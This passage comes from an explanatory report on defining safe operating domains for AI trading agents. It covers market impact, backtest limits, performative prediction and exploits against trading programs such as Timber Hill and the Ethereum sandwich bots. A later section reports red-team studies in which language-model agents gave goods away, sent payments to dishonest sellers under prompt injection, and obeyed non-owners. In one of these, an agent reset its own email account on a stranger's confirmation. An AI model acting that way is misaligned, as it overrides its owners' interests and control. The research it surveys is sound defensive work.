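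In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a narrower and more precise argument against economists' use of past statistical relationships to predict the effects of new government policies. He said those relationships depended on what people expected the government to do, so a change of policy could alter them. For example, if unemployment had tended to fall when inflation was unexpectedly high, a government might try to keep inflation high permanently. Firms and workers would come to expect the high inflation, and unemployment would return to where it was.

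For a trading agent, the policy is its trading rule. Suppose a share has usually recovered within an hour after falling by 1%, and a developer builds an agent that buys a large amount after every such fall. Other traders notice the purchases and start buying before the fall reaches 1%, so the pattern the agent relied on disappears. In Lillo's model, the agent's new rule has changed ε̂, the order that others expect. The Lucas critique also casts doubt on Y, σ and V in the impact formula, because each was estimated when traders followed other rules.

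But Lucas showed only that a regularity can vanish when policy changes, and according to Bouchaud and colleagues, the square-root law has so far held across types of asset, trading venues, periods and trading strategies. It is not yet known whether the constant Y is equally stable, and Sato and Kanazawa ask whether it shifts when an exchange changes its rules. A developer can therefore have some confidence in the shape of the curve, but less in the value of Y. Patterns that make a trading rule profitable deserve the least trust, because other traders have a reason to exploit them until they disappear.

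### Why recorded prices are a poor test

Developers usually test a trading agent by running it on recorded prices and calculating what it would have earned, which traders call a backtest. Bouchaud and colleagues describe, following Bonart, a way of splitting price changes that shows what this test omits:

x = y + j

Here x is the price change that occurs when the agent trades, y is the change that would have occurred without the agent, and j is the difference the agent makes. A recording from before the agent's deployment contains only y. The backtest treats y as x, so it assumes j is zero.

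Suppose a backtest shows an average gain of 0.30%, regardless of trade size, each time the agent buys a share and later sells it. Impact grows with the square root of the amount traded so far, so the average cost of impact while buying is two thirds of the final price rise. Suppose this rise has faded by the time the agent sells, and that selling costs the same again. With Y = 1 and a volatility of 2%, trading 1% of daily volume costs 0.27% in total, which leaves a gain of 0.03%. Trading 4% costs 0.53%, which results in a loss of 0.23%.

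A developer can correct for this average cost by adding the square-root formula to the test. No similar correction is available for inference, because the traders in the recording had never encountered the agent and had no expectations about it. The recording also omits crowding. If a hundred firms later deploy similar agents, each will have tested its own on data from before any of them traded, as if it alone had found the opportunity. Machine-learning researchers study a related problem, performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the data it was meant to predict.

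AFM adds that markets under stress depart from the historical patterns that developers use to train and validate models. Backtests are therefore least reliable near the edge of an operating domain, where the developer needs to know whether the agent will stop in time. They can still show whether an agent reads prices correctly and obeys its order limits, since neither depends on how others respond to its trades. Similarly, recorded road scenes can test a car's sensing but not its planning.

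### When an agent is small enough

An agent can treat the market as given when its own impact is too small to matter for its safety case. Rearranging the square-root law gives the largest order that keeps average impact below a chosen tolerance:

Q / V = (tolerance / (Y × σ))²

With Y = 1, a volatility of 2% and a tolerance of 0.1%, the limit is 0.25% of daily volume. For a stock that trades 10 million shares a day, that is 25,000 shares. A household investor's agent would rarely come close to the limit in a large company's stock, but it might in a thinly traded one. The limit applies to everything the agent buys as part of one decision, so twenty-five orders of 1,000 shares would use it up.

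Prices can move against even a very small agent. Bucci and colleagues found that orders below 0.01% of daily volume came with larger price changes than they could plausibly cause. They attribute this to other investors trading in the same direction. If others buy 1% of the day's volume and an agent buys 0.01%, the law gives a total rise of 0.201%, of which the agent's order adds about 0.001%. The agent's developer needs to account for the total rise, even though the agent's own impact is negligible.

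Trades that are small for one agent can move the price too far when many agents make them at once. Forty copies that each stay within the 0.25% limit can together buy 10% of the day's volume and raise the price by 0.63%, six times the tolerance. A developer can prevent this among its own copies by setting one limit for all of them, just as a robotaxi company has to consider its whole fleet. But orders are anonymous, so the developer can't see how many rival firms run similar agents. An exchange or regulator with account records like those in the Tokyo data could add up the orders and detect the problem, but the developer would still have to define its agent's operating domain without knowing the total.

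## How opponents find and use an agent's limits

An opponent looks for trades on which an agent will lose money and makes them as often as it can. It may know more than the agent about what a share is worth. It may work out the agent's rule from a few cheap trades and then trade against it. Or it may know that the agent will soon have to sell, and sell first. Testing an agent against ordinary customers reveals little about how it would do against such opponents.

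### Trading with someone who knows more

The dealer in the earlier example knew whether a share was worth $18 or $22 and cost the agent $2 on every sale. In most markets, an agent cannot tell such a dealer from someone who just wants to own the share. In 1985, the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, should set prices when it cannot tell the two apart.

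Suppose again that the share is equally likely to be worth $18 or $22, and that a fraction μ of the people who come to trade know which. The rest buy or sell with equal probability, whatever the share is worth. If it is worth $22, all the informed traders buy and so do half of the others, so the chance that the next person buys is (1 + μ)/2. If it is worth $18, that chance is (1 − μ)/2. A purchase is therefore evidence that the share is worth $22, and the selling price at which the market maker breaks even is:

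selling price = 18 + 4 × (1 + μ)/2 = 20 + 2μ

The buying price is 20 − 2μ by the same reasoning. If 20% of traders are informed, the market maker should sell at $20.40 and buy at $19.60. Uninformed customers pay the difference, which covers the market maker's losses to informed traders.

The table shows what happens to an agent that sells at $20.40 while the mix of traders changes.

| Informed traders | Average value of the shares it sells | Gain or loss per share |
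|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.00 | +$0.40 |
| 20% | $20.40 | 0 |
| 50% | $21.00 | −$0.60 |
| 80% | $21.60 | −$1.20 |

Only the people who choose to trade differ between rows; the share and the agent stay the same. The agent influences who trades, because informed traders go to whichever market maker has the most outdated price. A developer who measured 20% during a trial could therefore face 50% after deployment. An operating domain could set a maximum for μ, but nobody can observe μ directly, so the agent would have to infer it from losses it had already made.

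In the model, the market maker also learns from each trade. After somebody buys at $20.40, the probability that the share is worth $22 rises from 50% to 60%, so the market maker should raise its selling price to about $20.77 and its buying price to $20.00. A program on the Oslo stock exchange raised both prices after a sale in a way that a pair of day traders learned to exploit.

### The Timber Hill case

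Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, acted as market maker in several Norwegian shares that few people traded. Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, who traded from home, noticed that the firm's program moved its buying and selling prices after every trade, however small. They did not know each other and found the weakness independently, according to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). Information Age reported that Larsen told a newspaper the system was "fairly obvious" and that a few trades against it were enough to see how it behaved.

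Each man first bought a large block of shares at the program's normal price. He then made several small purchases, and the program raised its price after each one. He then sold the block back to the program at the higher price. Both men also did the reverse, selling first and buying back more cheaply.

An example with invented numbers shows why this worked. The program offers to buy at 99 kroner and sell at 100. It raises both prices by 0.50 after each purchase from it and lowers them by 0.50 after each sale to it. It will buy up to 2,500 shares at a time.

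| Step | Trades | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the block | 5,000 shares at 100 | −500,000 |
| Push up the price | 10 shares each at 100.50, 101, 101.50 and 102 | −4,050 |
| Sell everything back | 2,500 shares at 101.50, 2,500 at 101, 40 at 100.50 | +510,270 |

The trader makes 6,220 kroner. The small purchases totalled only forty shares but raised the price the program would pay for 5,000 shares by 2 kroner. Glosten and Milgrom's model supports raising prices after a purchase, but in practice a purchase of ten shares is much weaker evidence than one of 5,000. If the program had moved its prices by 0.50 kroner for every 5,000 shares traded, forty shares would have moved them by less than a hundredth of a krone.

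The real gains were similar. Prosecutors charged one man with 42 episodes and the other with 30, between November 2007 and March 2008. The men grossed 243,000 and 156,442 kroner respectively, or about 5,800 and 5,200 per episode, though they sometimes lost money.

Norges Høyesterett noted that the method worked because few others were trading the shares, and that the men usually had to finish within minutes, before someone else disturbed the pattern. An operating domain that required a minimum amount of trading by others would probably have prevented this. But a market maker is most useful in shares that few others trade, so the requirement would also have excluded much of the program's work.

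Monitoring detected the pattern but did not stop it. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange briefly halted trading in one of the shares. The charges nevertheless include trades up to the end of that month. Falkenberg Kjøde (2010) reports in *Robotsaken*, a set of seminar slides on the case, that the exchange examined well over a hundred episodes. In most of them, three of the exchange's member firms accounted for 80 to 90% of the trading.

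In October 2010 a district court convicted both men of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

The Supreme Court's majority agreed that the trades fitted the legal definition of manipulation, because they gave misleading signals and produced an artificial price. It still found, with some doubt, that the law was not meant to punish such trades. The men had traded openly and were too small as traders to do the market much harm, and expert witnesses said that other traders widely accepted what they did. The trades had also led Timber Hill to abandon an irrational rule. Justice Tønder accepted the same definition but dissented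 from making an exception for these trades.

The majority also noted that a firm may sensibly accept that some counterparties will profit from its program's flaws, because a better program could cost more than the losses. This matters for safety claims because an exploitable agent can be safe if somebody has bounded the losses its flaws can cause.

### Why average test results mislead

A developer might never have found Timber Hill's weakness by letting the program trade with ordinary customers, since few of them would buy ten shares, then ten more, and then sell 5,000. The same problem appears in a simpler form with numbers. Suppose an agent can meet 10,000 different situations and makes a serious mistake in exactly one. If a tester draws 1,000 encounters at random, each situation being equally likely every time, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once is:

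1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The developer therefore has about a 90% chance of seeing a perfect record. A 95% chance of seeing the mistake would require about 30,000 random encounters.

An opponent that can choose among the 10,000 situations, and tries them in random order, will find the one where the agent fails after about 5,000 attempts on average and 10,000 at most. It can then repeat that situation. If the mistake costs the agent $100, the agent loses an average of one cent per encounter with random customers, but $100 each time the opponent repeats the situation. A test that estimated the one-cent average perfectly would not show how much the agent could lose to an opponent.

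Real opponents rarely have to search blindly. Larsen needed only a few trades because he learned something about the rule from each price change. Someone with a copy of the agent's software could search without trading. Opponents can also divide the work, with a hundred of them trying a hundred situations each, for example.

Searching still costs money, so a developer can make it unprofitable by limiting what an opponent can earn from a fault. If each attempt costs $1, trying everything costs up to $10,000, which the opponent could recover by exploiting the fault a hundred times at $100 each. If the agent stopped after ten such losses, the opponent could earn at most $1,000, less than the expected $5,000 cost of the search, even though the fault remained. This works only if the agent recognises the losses as related and the opponent cannot start again under another name.

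Because a language-model agent takes in ordinary text, it can face far more than 10,000 situations, too many for a tester or an opponent to try. The opponent still has the easier job because it needs to find only one situation it can exploit, while the developer has to show that there are none.

### The Ethereum bots

Opponents may use more elaborate methods when the prize is larger. On Ethereum, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions, new transactions wait in a public queue before entering the record in batches called blocks. Automated traders known as sandwich bots monitor the queue for large purchases. A bot buys the same token just before a large purchase pushes the price up, then sells just afterwards.

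Prosecutors allege that in April 2023 brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno set a trap for these bots. They allegedly planned it for months and studied how their targets traded, according to the IRS's *Two brothers arrested for attacking the Ethereum blockchain and stealing $25 million* (2024). CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024), citing the indictment, adds that they targeted three traders, used bait transactions to learn how the bots behaved, and set up 16 validators, the participants who propose new blocks.

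BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* describes how the trap worked:

1. The brothers put eight purchases in the public queue as bait, at a moment when one of their own validators was due to propose the next block.
2. The bots prepared to buy the same tokens first and sell them afterwards. An intermediary called a relay kept these plans hidden. It was supposed to show a block's contents to the validator only after the validator had signed a commitment to publish the block unchanged.
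3. The brothers signed the commitment incorrectly. The relay did not check it properly and revealed the contents, but the Ethereum network rejected the block because of the faulty signature.
4. They then assembled and correctly signed a second block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait purchases with large sales of tokens that the brothers owned.

The bots bought as planned and drove up the price. The brothers sold to them at that price, leaving the bots with nearly worthless tokens and a loss of about $25 million. It took about 12 seconds. The Ethereum network's penalty for signing two competing blocks was roughly one ether.

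Timber Hill's program lost money because its own pricing rule was poor. The bots' rule worked only while nobody could see and rearrange their trades before publication, which the relay normally prevented. Their operating domain would have needed a condition such as "the relay reveals a block only after a valid signature". Every block the bots had previously traded in could have satisfied it. The brothers looked for a way to make that condition false at a moment they chose, whereas nobody times rain to break a car's weather condition at the worst moment.

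Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and money laundering in May 2024. Their lawyers called the trades legitimate in a very competitive market (Raymond, *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*). The trial ended in November 2025 when the jury could not agree on a verdict. One juror said the jury agreed on the facts but struggled to apply the law to them (NDTV, *US Judge Declares Mistrial In MIT Grad Brothers' $25 Million Crypto Fraud*).

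On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim, and the judge found none. The bait transactions contained no promise to the bots. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that Clarke did not decide whether the conduct was moral or broke some other law. She described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment without the safeguards of regulated markets.

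She relied partly on an earlier case, in which Avraham Eisenberg borrowed more than $100 million in 2022 from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that lent against the market value of customers' positions. At one stage, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), Eisenberg sold the platform's own token on three other exchanges. The price fell, which raised the value of a bet he held against the token, and he used that bet as collateral for a larger loan. A jury convicted him, but in 2025 a judge set aside the wire fraud conviction because prosecutors had not proved a false statement.

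Mango's lending rule depended on a price that the borrower could move. Many conditions in a market agent's domain would have the same weakness, including the earlier example that the price must be within 2% of yesterday's close. A developer can still use such a condition, but has to ask who could make it true or false and how much that would cost them.

These cases also show that a developer can't always rely on the law to keep opponents away. Criminal law deters most people who might attack a robotaxi, but the Norwegian traders and the Peraire-Bueno brothers went free. Regulated exchanges offer more protection. According to Steptoe, Clarke distinguished the brothers' conduct from spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, because regulated markets have rules against spoofing.

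### How long a weakness lasts

Timber Hill changed its program. After the Ethereum attack, relays tightened their checks. BTC-Echo reports that services now let traders bypass the public queue by sending transactions directly to the people who assemble blocks. In both cases, opponents could no longer rely on the weakness because exploiting it had prompted a fix.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, made a general claim of this kind in a 2009 essay, *Markets are Anti-Inductive*. Induction, or expecting the future to resemble the past, works well for most of nature. He argued that relying on it in markets loses money, because traders exploit the patterns they notice until those patterns disappear, as in the earlier example of the agent that bought after every 1% fall.

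Other traders can notice an agent's habits. If a program always raises its price after a purchase, they profit from that pattern until its owner changes the program or runs out of money. On this view, a long record of safe trading can be misleading, because it gives opponents more data about the agent while making its developer more confident.

Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. The square-root impact law, for example, has persisted although traders have known about it for years. Knowing that large orders move prices does not by itself let anyone profit. Timber Hill's weakness lasted at least four months even though two people were exploiting it and the exchange was receiving alarms. Patterns disappear when someone can profit from them and whoever loses money notices and can respond. A developer should therefore ask whether anyone would earn money by breaking each assumption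 in an operating domain.

### Agents built on language models

The programs described so far followed fixed rules, and opponents had to infer those rules from trades. An agent built on a language model also reads text written by its counterparties, who can try to persuade it. *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, argues that such agents must read untrusted sources to be useful, so opponents supply part of what the agents act on. One result is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the model follows them as if they came from its owner.

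The essay contrasts text with a fighter pilot's radar. Radar can be fooled, but it is still subject to physics, as is a hostile driver's braking. In text, a seller can claim any price, award or authority, and the agent's developer has no physical limits to help predict those claims.

Several experiments have tested agents against people or programs that tried to exploit them. In Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and talking to customers. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give some items away, often just by asking nicely. Most of them were having fun rather than seeking profit. The model also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

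In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic ran the shopkeeper agent on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave it better tools for checking costs, and added a second agent as manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but when the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on similar models, so an argument that persuaded one could well persuade the other.

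The *Wall Street Journal* let Anthropic install a similar vending machine in its newsroom and described the results the same month. Reporters talked the agent into cutting its prices to zero, and it ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. After the agent was upgraded to Sonnet 4.5 and given a manager, a reporter produced forged company documents, and everything became free again. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The main difference from Anthropic's office was that dozens of journalists were trying to break the agent and could see which attempts had worked.

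In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in November 2025, software agents instead of people looked for suitable offers from 300 businesses on behalf of 100 customers. Some businesses used fake credentials, false claims of popularity or prompt injection. When the buyers ran on GPT-4o or the smaller open models GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, prompt injection redirected every payment to the dishonest seller. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks. Sellers could also gain without lying, because many buyers accepted the first offer. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality.

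In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran a broader test, described in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents for two weeks, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break the agents. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, long-term memory, an email account and access to a shared chat server. The study found at least ten significant security breaches, including cases where agents obeyed people other than their owners and disclosed sensitive information.

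In one case, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a fictional password secret. The agent revealed that the secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool to do this, but as the researcher kept pressing, it eventually suggested resetting its whole email account. It twice asked the researcher, rather than its owner, for confirmation, then carried out the reset and lost access to its mail.

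A rule that requires confirmation offers little protection when the opponent gives the confirmation. This agent was not trading, but a purchasing agent would face the same problem if a supplier kept asking for an exception.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They gave the agents unusually broad permissions and ignored the software's security advice against letting strangers talk to an agent directly. Some attacks failed, but determined people found serious faults in this set-up within two weeks. A better-protected agent might last longer.

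These results don't measure the agents on sale now, because developers have since released newer models. Magentic Marketplace suggests that resistance can vary enormously between models, and the second phase of Project Vend shows that better tools and procedures reduce losses. The search calculation still applies to an improved agent. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an opponent who can send a thousand messages for almost nothing has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The amount the agent can lose in one successful attempt then matters as much as the success rate.

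### Whether publishing the domain gives opponents a target

Regulators and customers need to know an agent's operating domain to rely on the agent, but publishing the domain also shows opponents where the agent will stop and what it will do next. The danger is greatest if the agent has to sell when it reaches its limit. *Predatory Trading*, a 2005 paper by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, describes how rivals who know that a trader must sell will sell first and push the price down. They buy the shares back once the trader has sold at the lower price.

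In the earlier order book, each 1,000 shares sold lowered the price by one cent, and an agent that sold 50,000 received an average of $19.755. If a rival sells 20,000 shares first, at an average of $19.905, the agent starts at $19.80 and receives an average of only $19.555. Suppose other traders then offer 1,000 shares at $19.31, the last price paid, and 1,000 more at each cent above it. The rival buys back its 20,000 shares at an average of $19.405 and earns $10,000, and the agent receives $10,000 less than it would have without the rival.

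A published domain could let the rival create the emergency as well as profit from it. Suppose the agent holds 50,000 shares and has announced that it will sell them all if the price falls below $19.60, which is 2% below yesterday's close of $20.00.

| | Agent sells at the boundary | Agent only cancels its orders |
|---|---|---|
| Rival sells 41,000 shares, ending at $19.60 | Average $19.80 | Average $19.80 |
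| Agent's response when the best remaining offer is $19.59 | Sells 50,000 shares, down to $19.10 | Sells nothing |
| Rival buys back 41,000 shares | Average $19.30 | Average $19.80 |
| Rival's profit | $20,500 | $0 |

If the agent only cancels its orders when the price reaches the published boundary, a rival who pushes the price there earns nothing before trading costs and loses money after them. The agent still has some risk, because it owns shares whose price may fall. The danger of publishing the boundary therefore comes from how the agent responds when the price reaches it. A rival who wanted the agent out of the market, perhaps to take over its customers, could still profit by making it stop.

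Keeping the domain secret may not protect an agent, since Larsen and Veiby worked out Timber Hill's rule without reading anything the firm had published. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and engineers who design codes have long followed this principle. By the same reasoning, a developer should assume that opponents will learn an agent's limits, and should choose limits that remain safe when they do.

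Publication may also help a developer find faults before opponents use them, since outsiders can examine a published rule. In software, companies often pay people who report faults. This is harder in markets, because someone who finds a weakness in a trading agent can usually earn more by trading on it than by reporting it. Some people both exploit faults and report them. Soon after taking $25 million from the bots, the Peraire-Bueno brothers reported a different fault under the name "Low Carb Crusader", according to Protos.

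A trading agent has no secret as good as a code's key. A key can be long, random and easy to replace, so an enemy who knows the method still has to guess among an enormous number of keys. An agent's threshold might be 1.9% or 2.1%, and a rival can find out which by pushing the price a little further. But facts such as how many shares the agent holds today and when it plans to sell them are worth hiding, even if they will not stay hidden for long, because Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predators need this information.

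A developer can therefore publish the kinds of condition that define the agent's operating domain, what the agent does when a condition isn't met, and the most it can lose, while giving exact thresholds and current holdings only to the regulator. Customers would know what the developer is claiming, and rivals would have to spend money to find out the rest. The stated maximum loss must hold even after a rival learns this information. Otherwise, the developer was relying on secrecy for safety and should not have made the claim.

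## Whether a domain that reacts to the agent can be fixed in advance

A developer can fix a market agent's domain in advance without predicting how the market will respond, as long as they can bound the response. But the less they assume about the market, the less the agent can be allowed to do. In some cases, any bound would leave the agent nothing useful to do.

### The case for incoherence

The incoherence claim is that no set of market conditions can support a claim of safety once the agent starts trading. Part of the argument for it dates to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority and reach changes economic activity, and that this necessarily makes the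 forecast invalid.

An operating domain for a market agent relies on forecasts that other traders can react to. Suppose a developer publishes that an agent trades safely while a share stays within 2% of yesterday's close, and bases the claim on how rarely the price has left that range. Rivals who read this may start trading differently near the 2% line, and past prices would then no longer show how often the price leaves the range. If the developer measures again and publishes a new figure, the rivals can adjust again.

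The developer also cannot list everything opponents might do. The trap that caught the Ethereum bots depended on a faulty signature, which a list of ways to trade is unlikely to have included. Any list would also go out of date, because people keep inventing instruments and strategies, such as the one sandwich bots use.

If all this is right, a fixed domain describes a market that disappears when the agent enters it, and more testing would not help.

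### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The first answer to Morgenstern came in two separate papers. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied forecasts of prices, and Herbert Simon (1954) studied forecasts of elections. All three accepted that a published forecast can change the outcome and asked whether the forecast could still be correct.

Call the published forecast ŷ and the outcome y. The outcome depends on the forecast through a reaction function R:

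y = R(ŷ)

A forecast ŷ is correct if people's reaction to it produces the outcome it predicted, that is, if ŷ = R(ŷ). At least one correct forecast exists if R is bounded (the outcome stays within a fixed range) and continuous (a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump).

To prove this, suppose a price can only lie between $0 and $250. If the forecast is $0, the price cannot be below it, and if the forecast is $250, the price cannot be above it. So as the forecast rises from $0 to $250, the price minus the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less. Because this difference never jumps, it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

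Two invented markets show how this works. In the first, some buyers follow the forecast, so a higher forecast leads to a higher price:

price = 60 + 0.4 × forecast

In the second, suppliers who expect a high price produce more, and the extra supply pushes the price down:

price = 250 − 1.5 × forecast

A forecast of $100 is correct in both. But suppose the forecaster doesn't know the formula, starts with $104, and then always publishes the last price as the next forecast.

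| Forecast | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | $104.00 | $104.00 |
| After one revision | $101.60 | $94.00 |
| After two | $100.64 | $109.00 |
| After three | $100.26 | $86.50 |
| After four | $100.10 | $120.25 |

Each revision multiplies the error by 0.4 in the first market and by −1.5 in the second. The first forecaster soon gets very close to $100. The second market also has a correct forecast, but trial and error moves the forecaster further from it each time. Because a price cannot fall below zero, the forecast ends up alternating between $0 and $250.

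Someone who knew the formula could calculate the $100 directly. But Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find the correct one. Suppose suppliers in the second market expect the average of the forecast and their own guess of $80. A forecast of $100 leads them to expect $90, and the price is $115. The correct forecast is now about $108.57.

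Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg and Modigliani refuted the claim that public forecasts must fail, but they did not show that a correct one is always available.

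Continuity can fail too. Many traders leave orders to sell automatically at a certain price, and a forecast that triggers those sales could make the price change abruptly. If the price is $90 whenever the forecast is $100 or more, and $110 whenever the forecast is lower, no forecast is correct.

An operating domain can handle this because it needs only a range. "The price will be between $90 and $110" is correct in the last example, provided that no announcement, including this one, can push the price outside that range. The reaction must be bounded, but it doesn't have to be continuous, and the developer doesn't have to know its formula. A fixed domain is therefore coherent despite Morgenstern's argument, but it can be too wide to be useful. In the second market, the range that is certain to hold is $0 to $250, from which a customer would learn almost nothing about the agent's safety.

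### Retraining a model that changes its own data

The machine-learning theory of performative prediction deals with the same feedback. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) ask when a model settles down if its developer repeatedly deploys it, waits for people to react, and retrains it on the new data. Their answer uses the quantities in the table below, and the last column applies them to the two invented markets.

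| Symbol | Meaning | In the two markets |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The numbers that training adjusts in the model | The forecast |
| D(θ) | The distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those numbers | One certain price, 60 + 0.4θ or 250 − 1.5θ |
| ℓ(z; θ) | The model's loss on a piece of data z | The squared error, (z − θ)² |
| ε | Sensitivity: the most D(θ) can shift when θ changes by one unit | 0.4 or 1.5 |
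| γ | Strong convexity: the least sharply the loss curves upwards as θ changes | 2 |
| β | Smoothness: the most the slope of the loss can change when z or θ changes by one unit | 2 |

To measure a shift in D(θ), Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

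ε < γ / β

Each round of retraining then leaves at most εβ/γ of the remaining distance to that model. In both markets γ/β is 1. The first market's sensitivity of 0.4 is below this limit, so retraining converges, and each round leaves 0.4 of the error, as in the table of revisions. Retraining can fail to converge when ε is at least γ/β, and it does fail in the second market, where the sensitivity is 1.5. In the version where suppliers only half believe the forecast, the sensitivity falls to 0.75 and retraining would converge again.

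A stable model is the best model for the data it causes, but it need not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's records could then match its predictions perfectly, even though a different model might have led to fewer defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe. Accurate predictions after deployment are similarly weak evidence that a trading agent is safe.

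Sensitivity is more useful than convergence for writing a domain, because a fixed domain has to hold from the first day. If a developer knows ε, they can calculate an upper limit on how much worse the agent will do in a live market than in a test on recorded prices. Suppose the agent trades 100 shares at a time and lost an average of $2 per trade in the test. If deploying it shifts the distribution of prices by at most 5 cents a share, and each cent costs the agent at most $1 per trade, its average loss after deployment is at most $7 per trade. The developer can therefore state a limit on the average loss before deployment, even though the agent changes its market.

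But someone has to find ε, which they cannot do with a backtest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, classifies problems by how much the developer knows about D(θ). A developer who can simulate the reaction accurately can retrain as often as they like without touching the real market; otherwise, they have to deploy the model and observe what happens. The survey also explains why it is easier to verify that a model is stable than that it is the best possible one. Checking stability requires only the data that the deployed model produced, whereas proving that a model is the best requires knowing what every other model would have caused.

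The data can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, separates shifts that a model causes from those that come from outside, such as an ageing population in medicine. A trading agent's losses might rise because rivals have learned its habits or because the whole market has become more volatile. Limiting its trades would reduce the first problem but might not affect the second. The review also proposes a matrix to help developers choose safeguards according to how strongly a model affects its surroundings and how much harm this could do.

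People can react only to what they know or believe about a model. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that an institution can do better by disclosing one model and using another than by using the model it discloses, at the expense of the people who trusted the disclosure. A developer could similarly publish one limit on an agent's operating domain to influence other traders while the agent obeys a different one. Withholding an exact threshold from rivals while giving it to the regulator would not involve this deception.

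Performative prediction thus counts against the incoherence claim wherever someone can bound the market's sensitivity. It also gives some support to the weaker claim that nobody can verify the domain, because estimating the sensitivity may require the deployment that the estimate was supposed to justify. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite Kabra and Patel's finding that retraining can fail even under simple, realistic reactions, particularly when data are limited.

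### Opponents who remember

The basic theory of performative prediction also leaves out memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it assumes the surroundings respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Later versions drop this assumption, and developers of trading agents must too, since the Norwegian day traders profited by remembering how Timber Hill's program had responded to them.

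A developer could let an agent learn to deal with such opponents as it goes along, but a common measure of learning can make a bad strategy look perfect. Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, which compares its losses with those of the best single action it could have repeated. The standard version of regret assumes that the opponent would have behaved the same way whatever the learner did.

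Suppose a supplier charges a purchasing agent $11 for a part every week because it has learned that the agent always accepts. A week without the part would cost the agent $15, so accepting was the better choice in any given week, and the agent's standard regret is zero. But if the agent had refused to pay more than $10 from the start, the supplier would have lowered its price to $10 after two weeks. Over a year, the agent's costs would have been $530 (two weeks at $15 and fifty at $10) instead of $572.

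Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to capture this $42 difference. It compares the agent's losses with those it would have suffered if it had repeated one action throughout and the opponent had reacted to that:

policy regret = E[ Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Both sums run over the rounds t = 1 to T. Xₜ is the agent's action in round t. Its loss in that round, fₜ, is between 0 and 1 and may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The action y is the same in every round, and E is the average over any random choices the agent makes.

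A learner succeeds if its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee this against every opponent with unlimited memory.

Their proof needs only an opponent that remembers the agent's first action. Suppose an agent tosses a coin in the first round to choose between actions A and B. Neither action brings a loss in that round. If the agent chose A, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does, and if it chose B, it never loses anything. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent's expected total loss is 0.5 × 999 = 499.5, while an agent that always played B would have lost nothing. Learning cannot help, because only the first action mattered and the agent took it before it had learned anything. Replacing the coin with another rule doesn't help either, since the opponent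 can penalise any first action that the new rule might choose. The standard regret is again zero, because every action brings the same loss within each round.

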